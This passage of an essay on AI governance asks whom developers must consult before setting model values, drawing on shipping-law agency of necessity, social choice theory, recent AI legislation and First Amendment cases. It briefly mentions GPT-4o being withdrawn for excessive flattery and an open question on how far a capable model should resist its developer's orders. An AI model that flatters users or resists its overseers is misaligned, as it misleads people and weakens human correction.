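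A developer that leaves identifying its principal until last can pick whichever one suits it. It can say that it answers to all humanity if it would rather not ask, or survey its customers and call them the public if it wants an easy endorsement. A ship's master could not choose his principal this way, because the goods already had an owner.

### Four possible principals

Users are the easiest to reach, and they have a good claim to be heard on matters that mostly concern themselves, such as how bluntly a model should talk about their health. But people who dislike a model's values may have stopped using it, and some of the people it affects most have never used it. A job applicant has no say in how an employer's model reads her letter. If a man asks a chatbot for ways to harass his neighbour, the neighbour has more at stake than he does in whether the chatbot refuses.

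Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, start from a wider group, the "stakeholder population" of everyone an AI system will affect. They write that the developer would ideally consider all these people's preferences, with others speaking for those who cannot easily state their own, such as small children and animals. In practice, though, developers and researchers had mostly recruited the people who judge a model's answers through online labour markets such as Mechanical Turk and contractors such as Scale AI.

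Counting everyone affected fits Lord Kingsdown's point that an owner's claim to be heard grows with his stake. But for a widely used model, that means most people alive and many not yet born, who have no common way of making decisions. The citizens of a single state have an established one, and they can enforce the result against a company that operates in their country. Their weakness as a principal is that they leave out everyone else. If Americans alone decided how Claude or ChatGPT should discuss religion, people in Lagos and Jakarta would also have to live with the result.

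None of these groups is the right one to ask about every decision. A sensible approach is to choose the group according to who is affected. Users can decide matters that affect only users, a country's citizens can decide those that mainly affect that country, and the wider world has a claim to a say when the effects cross borders.

When the principal is a body of citizens, the developer can ask their legislature instead of asking them one by one. Voters choose legislators to decide on their behalf, so the legislature's answer counts as theirs within the limits of its authority, just as instructions from a merchant's agent at the port would have counted as the merchant's own. Many voters feel, often with reason, that their legislators represent them badly. The legislature is still their agent, though, and a developer would not gain the authority to decide for them by representing them better.

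### The editor's objection

Some object that a model, like a newspaper's editorial line, is its maker's own business. Property rights are only part of the case for this view. A free press is valuable largely because editors do not have to ask the public what to print. If a majority had to approve every opinion before it was published, unpopular opinions would vanish. Similarly, a religious minority might well prefer several companies with different models to one model with the majority's views.

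The reply begins with scale, since a change to one default in ChatGPT can alter what hundreds of millions of people read, and few of them could tell. Newspaper readers usually know that their paper has an editorial line and can see what it prints for everyone else, whereas a chatbot answers in private, on every subject, in the tone of a helpful assistant. Only a handful of companies make the leading models and they use similar training methods, so a user who switches may find much the same values.

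An AI developer's scale is little reason by itself to require the public's permission, since a novelist with a hundred million readers doesn't need permission either. Scale matters because it weakens competition and readers' awareness of what they are reading, and editorial freedom is safe largely because of those two things.

A stronger reply is that AI models affect people who do not use them. A newspaper affects non-readers mainly through its readers' opinions, and even then libel law limits what it may print. A model also affects non-users through the work it does, such as drafting a landlord's letter, sorting job applications or writing software that runs on other people's machines. Its policy on requests for help with stalking protects or exposes people who are not subscribers and so cannot object by cancelling.

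This does not mean governments should write a model's political opinions. The public might decide to leave those to the companies, as many constitutions leave newspapers to their editors. Some people think press freedom is a natural right that constitutions merely recognise, and would say no public decision is needed. Others think editors have their freedom because the public granted it. On that view, a developer who claims the same freedom is relying on permission the public gave to newspapers.

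### A hundred shippers

A developer might accept that it has a principal but say that there are too many people to ask. The closest shipping case is the High Court of Australia's *Burns Philp and Company Limited v Gillespie Brothers Proprietary Limited* (1947). The steamship Mangola left Sydney on 13 December 1941, days after war with Japan began, with goods for more than a hundred consignees, including flour that Gillespie Brothers was sending to Singapore and Malaya. The Torres Strait was closed, so the navy recalled the ship from Port Moresby and sent it around the south and west of Australia. As it neared Java, the commodore of its convoy diverted it to Batavia, now Jakarta. On the way, another ship in the convoy rammed the Mangola and damaged its steering gear.

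The ship anchored on 8 February 1942 in a port crowded with more than a hundred ships. The bills of lading allowed the master to unload there, and he pressed the naval authorities for a berth, pointing out that his cargo included blood plasma. Labour was scarce and he never got one. Singapore fell on 15 February, and Japanese aircraft bombed Batavia twice. On 19 February the master went ashore for the first time, and Naval Control told him that all shipping had to leave within 24 hours. When he asked to send a message to Sydney, an officer told him, wrongly, that the armed services had taken over all communications and would not accept private messages. He was not allowed to use the ship's radio either.

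The ship missed its convoy because low water pressure slowed the filling of its tanks. On 21 February the master went to meet another convoy but found no ships, so he decided, he wrote in his diary, to "beat it for Australia". He reached Fremantle on 2 March and Sydney a month later. The shipowner, Burns Philp, would not release the flour until Gillespie paid a further £795 3s. 7d. for its carriage from Batavia to Fremantle. Gillespie paid under protest and sued. Burns Philp's only defence was that the master had been Gillespie's agent of necessity, and Gillespie answered that the master had never asked for instructions.

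The trial judge asked the master why he had sent no message. The master said there was no time for a cable to reach Sydney and for "over 100 shippers to be notified and get their opinions". He added that even if they had all said the same thing, he could not have picked their cargoes out of the ship.

Chief Justice Latham fully accepted this but also loosened the rule. He treated the practicability of reaching the owners as only one factor in whether the master had acted prudently. The owners of a general cargo may send conflicting instructions, or none, and no court had yet decided that a master "becomes legally paralysed" when that happens. Latham would have let Burns Philp keep the money.

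The other four judges disagreed with him about the result. According to the CML CMI Database, a collection of maritime case summaries, Justice Dixon reasoned that the master had fled to save the ship and its cargo as a single venture and had done nothing specifically for the flour. Maritime law has separate rules, called general average, for sharing the cost of sacrifices made for ship and cargo together, and both sides agreed that those rules gave Burns Philp nothing. In Cargo ex Argos, by contrast, the master had taken special trouble over the petroleum.

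Gillespie therefore won, but not because the master had failed to ask. Justice Starke, in the majority, rejected that complaint because the Japanese were advancing fast, the cargo had many owners and the situation was changing from hour to hour. According to the database, Dixon rejected it too. So the narrower part of Latham's view, that nobody could have asked the shippers from Batavia in time, had support in the majority. His broader remarks about conflicting instructions would help an AI developer more, but they come from a dissent.

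Another owner of goods on the same voyage had already sued. In Barker v Burns Philp (1944), Chief Justice Jordan of New South Wales held that the company could not charge for the return because the master had not communicated with the owners, and could have got their instructions if he had been more diligent. Gillespie's case reached Jordan two years later, with the same number of shippers but fuller evidence about the chances of getting a message through. This time he thought it ludicrous to suggest that the master should have waited for the owners' wishes before running for shelter.

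A detail in Dixon's judgment in the High Court of Australia supports the same reading. Burns Philp claimed nothing for the final leg from Fremantle to Sydney, because it believed the claim would fail since it had not consulted the shippers before leaving Fremantle. There were as many shippers as before, but the ship was now safe in an Australian port, and the company did not argue that there were too many to ask.

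The House of Lords treated the number of principals similarly in The Troilus (1951), a salvage case which the Court of Appeal quoted in The Choko Star. Lord Porter said that a ship's master deciding whether to accept help deserves considerable latitude, especially with a general cargo, because contacting the various owners is "a difficult task involving much delay". On this view, replies take longer when there are many principals, but the court must still compare that time with the deadline.

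A nation has far more members than the Mangola had shippers, but it is easier to ask in one respect, because it has an assembly and a rule for settling differences, which the shippers lacked. A developer can also follow different instructions for different people more freely than the master could, since it can give its model one set of instructions in France and another in Japan.

### When the public disagrees

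Latham's worry about conflicting instructions is harder to answer. A divided public might have no single answer, however long anyone waits. Suppose three voters must choose how a model should respond to adults who ask for help with a dangerously long fast. It can refuse, give a partial answer with warnings, or answer in full.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
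| Ben | Refuse | Warn | Answer |
| Clare | Warn | Answer | Refuse |
| Dev | Answer | Refuse | Warn |

Each ranking makes sense. Dev, for example, thinks half an answer is the most dangerous kind, because people skip the warnings and follow incomplete advice. But Ben and Dev prefer refusing to warning, Ben and Clare prefer warning to answering, and Clare and Dev prefer answering to refusing. Whichever policy the group adopts, two of its three members would prefer the same alternative. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who described it.

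Whoever sets the order of voting can now decide the result. If the group first votes between refusing and warning, refusing wins but then loses to answering. If it first votes between warning and answering, warning wins but then loses to refusing. If it first votes between answering and refusing, answering wins but then loses to warning.

Not every disagreement produces a majority cycle. If Dev's second choice were warning instead of refusing, warning would beat both alternatives by two votes to one. The economist Duncan Black showed in the 1940s that majority cycles cannot arise among an odd number of voters if the options lie along a line, such as from strict to lenient, and each voter likes an option less the further it is from his favourite. Many questions about refusals probably fit this pattern. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025)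 includes a proof that if there are three or more options and none beats all the others, there must be a cycle. The reverse does not hold, because one option may beat all the others while those others form a cycle.

Once there is a cycle, the choice of voting rule matters a lot. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options, in which three well-known voting rules produce three different winners from the same ballots. They also explain the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem about turning individual rankings into a group ranking. Arrow wanted a method that works for any set of rankings, always produces a consistent order, and puts one option above another whenever everybody does. He also wanted the group's order of any two options to depend only on how people rank those two. He proved that with three or more options, only a dictatorship meets all these conditions.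 The usual response is to relax the last condition.

These results do not show that a developer is better placed to answer, because a developer that trains on human judgments is already running a kind of vote. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain how. The usual method gives each answer y a score r(y) and assumes that the chance of a random person preferring y to another answer z is

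1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z))))

Training then fits the scores to people's choices. With unlimited data, and with each answer free to take any score, the scores rank the answers exactly as the Borda count would. This voting rule ranks each option by how often people prefer it to a randomly chosen rival. With three options, that is the same as giving two points for each first place and one for each second.

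The Borda count favours broadly acceptable compromises, and *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) points out that it can reject the option most people rank first. If three people share Ben's ranking and two share Clare's, a majority ranks refusing first, but refusing gets six points and warning gets seven. Legislators might choose the same compromise, but they would know which voting rule they were using.

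Real training is less orderly than this. According to Halpern and colleagues, a method that has to score answers nobody has rated can rank one answer above another even when every rater preferred the second. If each person makes only one comparison, a developer also cannot tell whether the public hardly cares or is evenly split between strong opposing views. A developer deciding for the public should know which is true, because people who hardly care will not much mind its choice.

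Their survey discusses choosing by lottery as a way to avoid breaking a cycle arbitrarily. For Ben, Clare and Dev, the best lottery gives each policy a one-in-three chance. That might suit a question of style, but it works badly for refusals because a user can keep asking. After three independent tries, the user would have about a 70 per cent chance of getting the full answer at least once.

Legislatures and elections exist to produce an answer where there was none before, such as what the school leaving age should be. People accept the result because they accepted the procedure in advance, and those who lose can try again later. The order of votes may sometimes decide the outcome, and a chairman can exploit this, but the public can change its own procedure. Disagreement is therefore a reason to ask the public, because a developer that picks one of the three policies itself also breaks the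 cycle, but with a rule that nobody else agreed to.

### Absent or incapable

The owners of the Bonaparte's iron were absent, but they could decide once a letter reached them. A principal who lacks mental capacity may be unable to decide even when present. In Re F, the House of Lords considered the case of a woman with a serious mental disability whose doctors proposed to sterilise her. She could not consent, and English law then gave nobody the power to consent for her.

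Lord Goff drew on the shipping cases, including *Australasian Steam Navigation Co v Morse*, but treated her condition as permanent rather than as an emergency. Where someone will never be able to decide, waiting achieves nothing, so those who care for her may do what a reasonable person would do in her best interests. He added that nobody may step in on this ground if a more appropriate person is available and willing to act, or against any wishes that the person being helped is able to form rationally.

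A developer who says that ordinary people do not understand AI well enough to set its values is claiming incapacity, even without using the word. But people who lack knowledge can still be capable of deciding, as a merchant who knows nothing about seamanship can decide whether to pledge his cargo once someone explains what is at stake. Disagreement is not incapacity either, since Ben, Clare and Dev each know what they want.

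Future people really cannot answer, and waiting would not make it possible to ask those who will be born in 2150. A developer is therefore not at fault for failing to ask them. But Goff's first limit still applies, because legislatures already decide for future people whenever they borrow money or bury nuclear waste, and Wales has a commissioner whose job is to protect their interests. A company that profits from the decision is unlikely to be the first choice to protect them. It can help future people most directly by avoiding choices that they could not reverse.

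### The rest of the world

Most people alive today can speak for themselves, but they have no world legislature to do it through. The United Nations General Assembly represents governments, and most of its resolutions are only recommendations. In this sense, a developer that names all of humanity as its principal is right that it cannot ask everyone.

However, a developer can ask many of the people in the world. By Kingsdown's reasoning, a ship's master who could telegraph half of his cargo owners would still have to ask them before pledging their goods, even if he could not reach the other half. Similarly, the lack of a world parliament does not excuse a developer from asking Canadians through theirs. Some governments do not represent their people, and a developer should not treat an unelected ruler's answer as that of his subjects. The developer's claim of necessity is stronger only for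 people under such governments.

Asking country by country works if the model can behave differently in each. Conitzer and colleagues consider building separate systems, including one for each country based on its citizens' feedback. They warn that this could divide people unnecessarily and that systems with different goals might come into conflict. For erotica, blasphemy or party politics, those risks may be acceptable, since countries already have different laws on them.

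For other decisions, borders make little difference. A biological weapon made with a model's help in one country can start an epidemic in another, so everyone has a stake in whether the model refuses. A world legislature would be most useful for decisions like this, but there is also much less disagreement to resolve. More than 180 states have joined the 1972 convention that bans such weapons, so a developer already has something close to an instruction. States can also agree in advance on who may act for strangers, as they did for ships' masters in the Salvage Convention of 1989, though that agreement took years to become part of English law.

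The global public is hardest to consult on questions that are contested and cannot be settled country by country. One example is how far a very capable model should be able to resist its developer's orders, since a mistake in either direction could harm people everywhere. No existing body could determine what the world's public wants before the next model is due. A developer may have to choose for everyone on such questions, but it can still consult the countries within its reach and remain open to changing its decision.

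## Whether legislatures can answer in time

In sections 159 to 168 of the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke defended, within limits, a ruler's power to act for the public good without a law to authorise him. He called this power prerogative. The law protects a man's house, for example, but someone may have to pull it down to stop a fire next door from spreading.

Two of Locke's reasons concern the legislature. In some countries it is "not always in being", and it usually has too many members to act quickly on urgent business. Only an absent legislature resembles the owner whom a ship's master cannot reach, though people often confuse the two cases. Charles I called no Parliament between 1629 and 1640, and Charles II called none in the last years of his reign, so nobody could have got an answer from Parliament in those years, however long they were willing to wait. A slow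 legislature can still be asked, and whether its answer comes too late depends on the deadline.

Locke also thought that nobody could foresee every accident and write a law for it. He therefore thought the executive could act where the law gives no direction, but only until the legislature can "conveniently be assembled to provide for it".

Modern legislatures are seldom absent in Locke's first sense. The US Constitution requires Congress to meet at least once a year, and the British government can have Parliament recalled from a recess. Even in Texas and Montana, where the legislatures hold regular sessions only every other year, the governor can call a special session. So a developer who says that legislators could not have answered usually means that they are slow.

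Locke's argument supports a developer's case less than a king's, because he gave prerogative to an executive whom the people had trusted with power. He also warned that the reigns of good rulers were "most dangerous to the liberties of their people", because worse successors cited them as precedent for claiming the same powers. Similarly, if a company chooses excellent values without asking anybody, whoever runs it next can claim the same freedom.

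### Reply times

The table gives the dates of several recent laws, nearly all of them about AI. "Passed" is the date of the legislature's final vote or, for China, the date the regulators issued the rules.

| Law | Proposed | Passed | In force | Question answered | Value question or safety procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Coronavirus Act 2020 | 19 March 2020 | 25 March 2020 | Mostly 25 March 2020 | What powers may the state use in a pandemic? | Value question |
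| EU AI Act | April 2021 | May 2024 | 1 August 2024, with duties starting in stages from February 2025 | Which uses of AI are unacceptable, and what safeguards do risky ones need? | Both |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | What must large developers disclose about catastrophic risks? | Safety procedure |
| California SB 243 | January 2025 | September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | How must companion chatbots protect suicidal users and children? | Mostly safety procedure |
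| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | June 2025, signed in December | 1 January 2027 | What safety plans and incident reports must large developers produce? | Safety procedure |
| EU Omnibus, ban on intimate imagery | Package in November 2025, ban in March 2026 | June 2026 | 27 July 2026, with the ban applying from 2 December | May an AI system make sexual images of real people without their consent? | Value question |
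| China's rules on human-like AI services | December 2025 | April 2026 | 15 July 2026 | What kinds of companionship may a chatbot offer? | Value question |

A developer has the legislature's answer once a law passes, because it can comply before the law becomes enforceable. The EU AI Act took just over three years to pass, the two Californian bills about eight months each, and the Coronavirus Act six days.

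The European imagery ban is the most useful example, because it tells developers what their models must not do. It was added to the Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the AI Act and postpone some of its duties. The European Commission submitted the package on 19 November 2025, according to the Council of the European Union's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), and the original proposal did not mention intimate imagery. Around the new year, users got Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress real women in photographs. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, records that the Council added a ban to its negotiating position in March 2026 and that the European Parliament proposed an equivalent one. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions,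 according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* (2026), and the Council adopted the text on 29 June.

European legislators settled the main points of a refusal policy less than four months after they took up the question. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans AI systems that make realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexual activity, without explicit consent. The ban can also apply to a general-purpose system if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards against them. The regulation's preamble lists training a model to refuse among the possible safeguards. The ban does not cover cartoons or medical images made with the patient's consent.

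The legislators had some luck with timing. Parts of the AI Act covering high-risk systems would have begun to apply on 2 August 2026, and legislators wanted to postpone them before then. *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, describes that part of the package as having had "utmost priority". The imagery ban was included in a bill that legislators were already hurrying to pass, and a separate bill would probably have taken longer.

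Most of the American laws in the table do not settle value questions. SB 53 makes large developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. The RAISE Act covers similar ground. A company could obey both and still have to decide for itself whether its model should joke about Islam or help an adult with a dangerous fast. SB 243 goes a little further by requiring operators of companion chatbots to keep sexually explicit images from children, but most of it concerns warnings and procedures for users at risk of suicide.

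A later Californian law, SB 1119, does answer a value question. From 1 July 2027 it will require operators to take reasonable measures to stop companion chatbots giving minors "excessive praise or flattery", among other things. The civil liberties group FIRE objects in *California's new chatbot law has a free speech problem* that nobody can say what counts as excessive. This is a serious objection, but OpenAI's staff had to make the same judgement when they decided in April 2025 that GPT-4o had become too flattering.

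### What the dates leave out

The table includes only laws that passed, so it makes legislatures look more likely to answer than they are. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the CCIA, which represents technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131, or about one in nine, were enacted. A ship's master had to write if it was rational to expect an answer, but a developer who asks a randomly chosen state legislature cannot be very confident of getting one.

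Legislatures also answered most quickly on questions where nearly everybody agreed. When Minnesota's House of Representatives passed a ban on AI "nudification" on 23 April 2026, only one member voted against it. Reasonable people disagree far more about abortion or blasphemy, and legislators often prefer not to vote on those subjects. The imagery laws show that a legislature can handle the technical detail of a refusal policy in months, but they are weaker evidence that it could act as quickly on subjects that divide voters.

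The starting dates are arguable too. Before SB 53, California's legislature passed another bill on the safety of large models, SB 1047, which its sponsor introduced in February 2024 and the governor vetoed that September. Counting from the introduction of SB 1047, California took about nineteen months to pass SB 53. But a second attempt at a question goes faster because much of the argument has already taken place, and a developer who asks early benefits from that.

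No legislature could have decided in time whether OpenAI should withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o. Even the six days it took to pass the Coronavirus Act would have been too long. But OpenAI could have asked about flattery in general years earlier, as SB 1119 suggests.

The erotica decision had a much later deadline. OpenAI raised the possibility of letting ChatGPT produce sexual material for adults in the first draft of its Model Spec, in May 2024, and Altman later promised the feature for December 2025, nineteen months after the draft. California took less than half that time to pass SB 243, which also deals with sexual material and chatbots. Anthropic had 32 months between publishing its list of principles and replacing it with the constitution. A legislature working at the pace of the EU AI Act would have needed longer than that, but at California's pace it could have answered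 several questions about the constitution.

### Why legislatures take so long

Legislatures spend little of the time they take to answer a question considering it. The British government got the Coronavirus Act through Parliament in six days because it cleared the parliamentary timetable and because officials had already drafted much of the bill while planning for pandemic flu. Since Parliament had little time to examine the bill, it made most of the temporary powers expire after two years and arranged for MPs to vote every six months on whether to keep them. A legislature could also give a provisional answer to a question about AI and set dates for reviewing it. But most bills don't respond to an emergency, and they wait until a committee has time for them.

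Committees can also fight over which of them gets to examine AI. After winning majorities in both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterms, the Democrats considered a special House panel on AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes reports that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against the idea to protect their own jurisdiction.

Legislators know less about AI than the companies do, and Congress widened the gap in 1995 by closing its Office of Technology Assessment, which advised members on scientific questions. In November 2026 more than two dozen House members joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and respond quickly when AI systems malfunction. Lack of expertise is a good reason to delay rules on auditing a model's training, but a much weaker reason to delay decisions about values.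 A legislator doesn't need to understand neural networks to have a view on whether a chatbot should tell a lonely fourteen-year-old that nobody else understands her.

Developers have less reason to complain about lobbying, because they do some of it. In Connecticut, the CCIA opposed a broad AI bill, SB 5, at a committee hearing in March 2026 and asked the governor to veto it in May, but he signed it. In New York, the governor signed the RAISE Act only after six months and a negotiation that weakened it. Technology companies pressed for changes during that negotiation. Companies are entitled to argue against bad bills, and an objection may improve a law even if it delays it. But a company that pays to slow a legislature down cannot then use the delay as an excuse, for the same reason that the carmakers' regulator could not rely on months it had wasted itself. Each developer should be judged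 by its own conduct, so a firm that asked for a bill is not to blame for a rival's lobbying.

In the United States, conflict between the federal government and the states adds delay. Congress may preempt state laws, or override them with a federal rule. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and withholding some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. As Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out, the main federal efforts of the following year were that order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, "none of them a statute".

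State laws therefore remained in force unless a court or the state itself changed them. But the threat had some effect. Colorado had passed a broad AI law in 2024, and xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a narrower law centered on giving people notice. A developer that had treated the 2024 Act as the answer of Colorado's voters would have had to reconsider two years later. Legislatures can always change their minds, so this doesn't excuse a developer from asking, but it makes any single answer less likely to last.

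### Congress up to December 2026

At the beginning of December 2026, the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law. The bill closest to becoming one began as a draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on the draft in June, and the pair introduced it as the FRONTIER Act in July. The bill would cover developers who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and would stop states from imposing new requirements on them for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

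After the elections, Trahan released an outline of a revised bill that would let stronger state laws survive. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by December. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, complained that the three-year override was far too long, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). A new Congress meets in January 2027 with a Republican still in the White House. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects bipartisan interest but calls the scope and timing of any new law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). It cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice.

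The FRONTIER Act is a poor guide to how quickly Congress could answer a value question, because it hardly contains one. If Congress had passed it in the summer, developers would have learned more about whom to notify after an accident, but not about what their models should say on abortion.

The Take It Down Act is a better guide. It makes publishing intimate images of people without their consent a federal crime, including images made with AI, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. Senators first introduced it in June 2024. It passed the Senate but lapsed when that Congress ended, so they introduced it again in January 2025. The House approved it by 409 votes to 2, and the president signed it in May. Congress took eleven months to pass a law on a use of AI about which people largely agreed. The act regulates people who publish images and the sites that host them,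 but not the AI models themselves.

### The pacing problem

Many scholars think this slowness is part of a general pattern. Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert named it the pacing problem in a book they edited, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011). Marchant, a law professor, argued that technology was speeding up, and that the law was falling behind because statutes describe the world as it was when legislators wrote them and the institutions that ought to update them were getting slower. In later work with the ethicist Wendell Wallach, he proposed committees to coordinate government bodies, companies and other groups, and more use of "soft law" such as codes of conduct and technical standards.

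The EU AI Act supports much of this. The Commission proposed it nineteen months before ChatGPT appeared, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. In 2026 they postponed the duties for high-risk systems, by sixteen months for stand-alone systems and by a year for those built into products, partly because the technical standards were not ready.

Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, disputed the idea that law is losing a race with technology. Her *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007) separated several problems that people describe this way. A new technology may call for a new rule, leave it unclear how an old rule applies, or make an old rule too broad, too narrow or pointless. Often it does none of these, and existing law works. Fraud committed with a chatbot, for example, is still fraud. Meg Leta Jones's *Does Technology Drive Law?* (2018) criticised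 the assumption that technology develops by itself and law can only react. Existing laws already affect which technologies are worth building.

This criticism matters less for value questions, since the technical parts of a law usually go out of date fastest. A threshold of 10^26 operations may mean little in a few years, once developers can get the same performance from less computing. A rule against making sexual images of a real woman without her consent would have made sense in 1990 and probably will in 2050. A slow legislature is therefore better suited to setting principles than technical specifications.

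Soft law is quicker than legislation, but it is a poor remedy for a lack of public authority when the companies write it. A values document is itself a kind of soft law. A developer criticized for not consulting the public cannot answer by pointing to a code it agreed with its competitors, because only the competitors were consulted on it.

The pacing literature also compares average speeds, but the test for necessity applies to a particular decision. If a developer releases a new model every few months, a legislature that takes eight months to answer will be too late for one or two models. Its answer can still apply to the next one, and the developer can use a provisional default until then.

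### Asking a regulator

Legislatures have long dealt with their own slowness by settling a principle and leaving the details to a regulator. The EU AI Act, for example, requires the European Commission to publish guidelines on how to apply it. These do not bind the courts, but they show companies how the Commission interprets the law. Some of the Act's bans raise value questions, such as when an AI system's influence over somebody becomes unlawful manipulation. The Commission published guidelines on the banned practices on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans began to apply, so a developer unsure whether a chatbot was unlawfully manipulative could consult them without waiting for a new Act.

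The Commission has not always been so prompt. The Act gave it until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. It missed that date, and the law firm Paul, Weiss was still describing them as drafts when the Omnibus came out in July. The Omnibus attributes some of the burden on companies to late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Regulators and standards bodies can usually answer a narrow question faster than a parliament, but they can be slow too, so a developer should check how fast a particular regulator has been.

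China's rules on human-like AI services show how quickly a regulator can act. The Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft in December 2025 and gave the public about a month to comment. The draft covered AI that imitates a human personality and forms an emotional bond with the user. Under the draft, providers had to remind people to take a break after two hours, bring in a human when a user spoke of suicide, and keep content in line with "core socialist values". The final rules followed in spring 2026. Shortly before they took effect, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba were withdrawing such products (*ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom*, July 2026).

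China took under four months to go from draft to final rules on questions that a developer might call too subtle for government. Companies operating in China have to obey the rules, but a developer could not cite them as proof of what Chinese people want, because the public did not elect the officials who made them. The rules are better evidence that officials can regulate a chatbot's personality this quickly than that a democracy would, since elected governments usually have more objectors to satisfy.

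A regulator can answer only the questions that the legislature has given it. In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override state laws like Colorado's where they conflict. The privacy group EPIC replied that the agency has no power to override state law. Since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, American courts have also stopped deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. No American agency has clear authority to give developers guidance on, for example, how models should discuss religion.

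### What an American legislature may not say

That last example raises the best argument that a legislature is unreachable. The First Amendment to the US Constitution stops Congress and the states from making laws that abridge freedom of speech. If a model's answers are its developer's speech, Congress may be unable to tell the developer what political views the model should express, no matter how long the developer waits.

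The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024). Florida and Texas had passed laws limiting how large social media platforms could remove or demote users' posts. Texas said it wanted to correct the mix of viewpoints on the platforms. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws might apply to. But the majority also said that a platform can be engaging in its own expression when it chooses and arranges other people's posts, and that a state may not interfere with private speech "to advance its own vision of ideological balance".

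A statute requiring chatbots to treat both parties equally looks much like what Texas tried to do. In *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, Barthold (2026) argues that *Moody* covers a developer's choice of training data, its "alignment objectives" and its guardrails. He adds that Americans have their own right to receive information, whatever its source. FIRE warned in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that if AI output had no protection, the government would have "almost limitless power" over what information these systems may provide.

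Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority in *Moody*, wrote separately about a harder case, in which a platform's owners let a large language model decide what is hateful. She asked whether a human being with free speech rights had then made an expressive choice. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, relied on this passage in a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, as the law firm Mintz (2025) reports. The company had compared its chatbots to video game characters, whose words the First Amendment protects. According to Verfassungsblog (2025), a site on constitutional law, Conway found that the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". She said she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that they were. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, notes that the case settled without a final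 answer, though he thinks many outputs deserve protection.

Barrett's doubt is weakest where a developer has written down its values. Anthropic's constitution, for example, clearly contains human choices that express something. A ruling about social media supports this distinction. In Meta v. Bonta, in August 2026, Judge Edward Davila refused to block a California law restricting addictive feeds for children. According to Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts*, he thought that a feed driven by what users already like reflects their interests, and contrasted it with the moral judgments in a platform's published guidelines. By that reasoning, a model that only learns to please each user has a poor claim to First Amendment protection, while one trained on a considered statement of values has a good one. So the more deliberately a developer makes a value decision, the more likely the First Amendment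 is to prevent legislators from regulating it.

Courts have since tested AI laws, with mixed results. In 2025 Montana passed a law against deepfakes of candidates close to an election. A political committee sent mailers with AI-altered pictures of candidates wearing Pride buttons, then challenged the law. In September 2026 Judge Susan Watters found that the law probably discriminated by viewpoint, because it treated equally deceptive images differently depending on whether they attacked or promoted a candidate. Idaho State Journal's *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment* explains that her order protects only the people who sued, so Montana can still enforce the law against others. The case shows how quickly a law on political content runs into constitutional problems, but the speakers were human campaigners using AI as a tool, so it doesn't decide whether a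 chatbot's own answers are speech.

xAI has had less success against Minnesota's nudification ban. It argued, as Fortune (2026) reports, that the law defines intimate parts too broadly and covers what people routinely show in public. Judge Donovan Frank refused a temporary restraining order on 31 July, the day before the law took effect. In a passage quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge denies X.AI’s attempt to stop Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), he observed that xAI had filed its motion nearly three months after the governor signed the law and only three days before it took effect. A delay like that, he wrote, "suggests that harm is not immediate". This is the objection to self-made urgency, used by an American court against an AI developer.

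Frank refused a longer-lasting injunction on 4 September, and xAI gave notice of an appeal, according to MPR News (2026). Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*, stresses that the decision left the First Amendment question open. xAI had changed Grok in Minnesota by then, so at least one developer could follow a single state's rules for its model while arguing in court that the state had no right to impose them.

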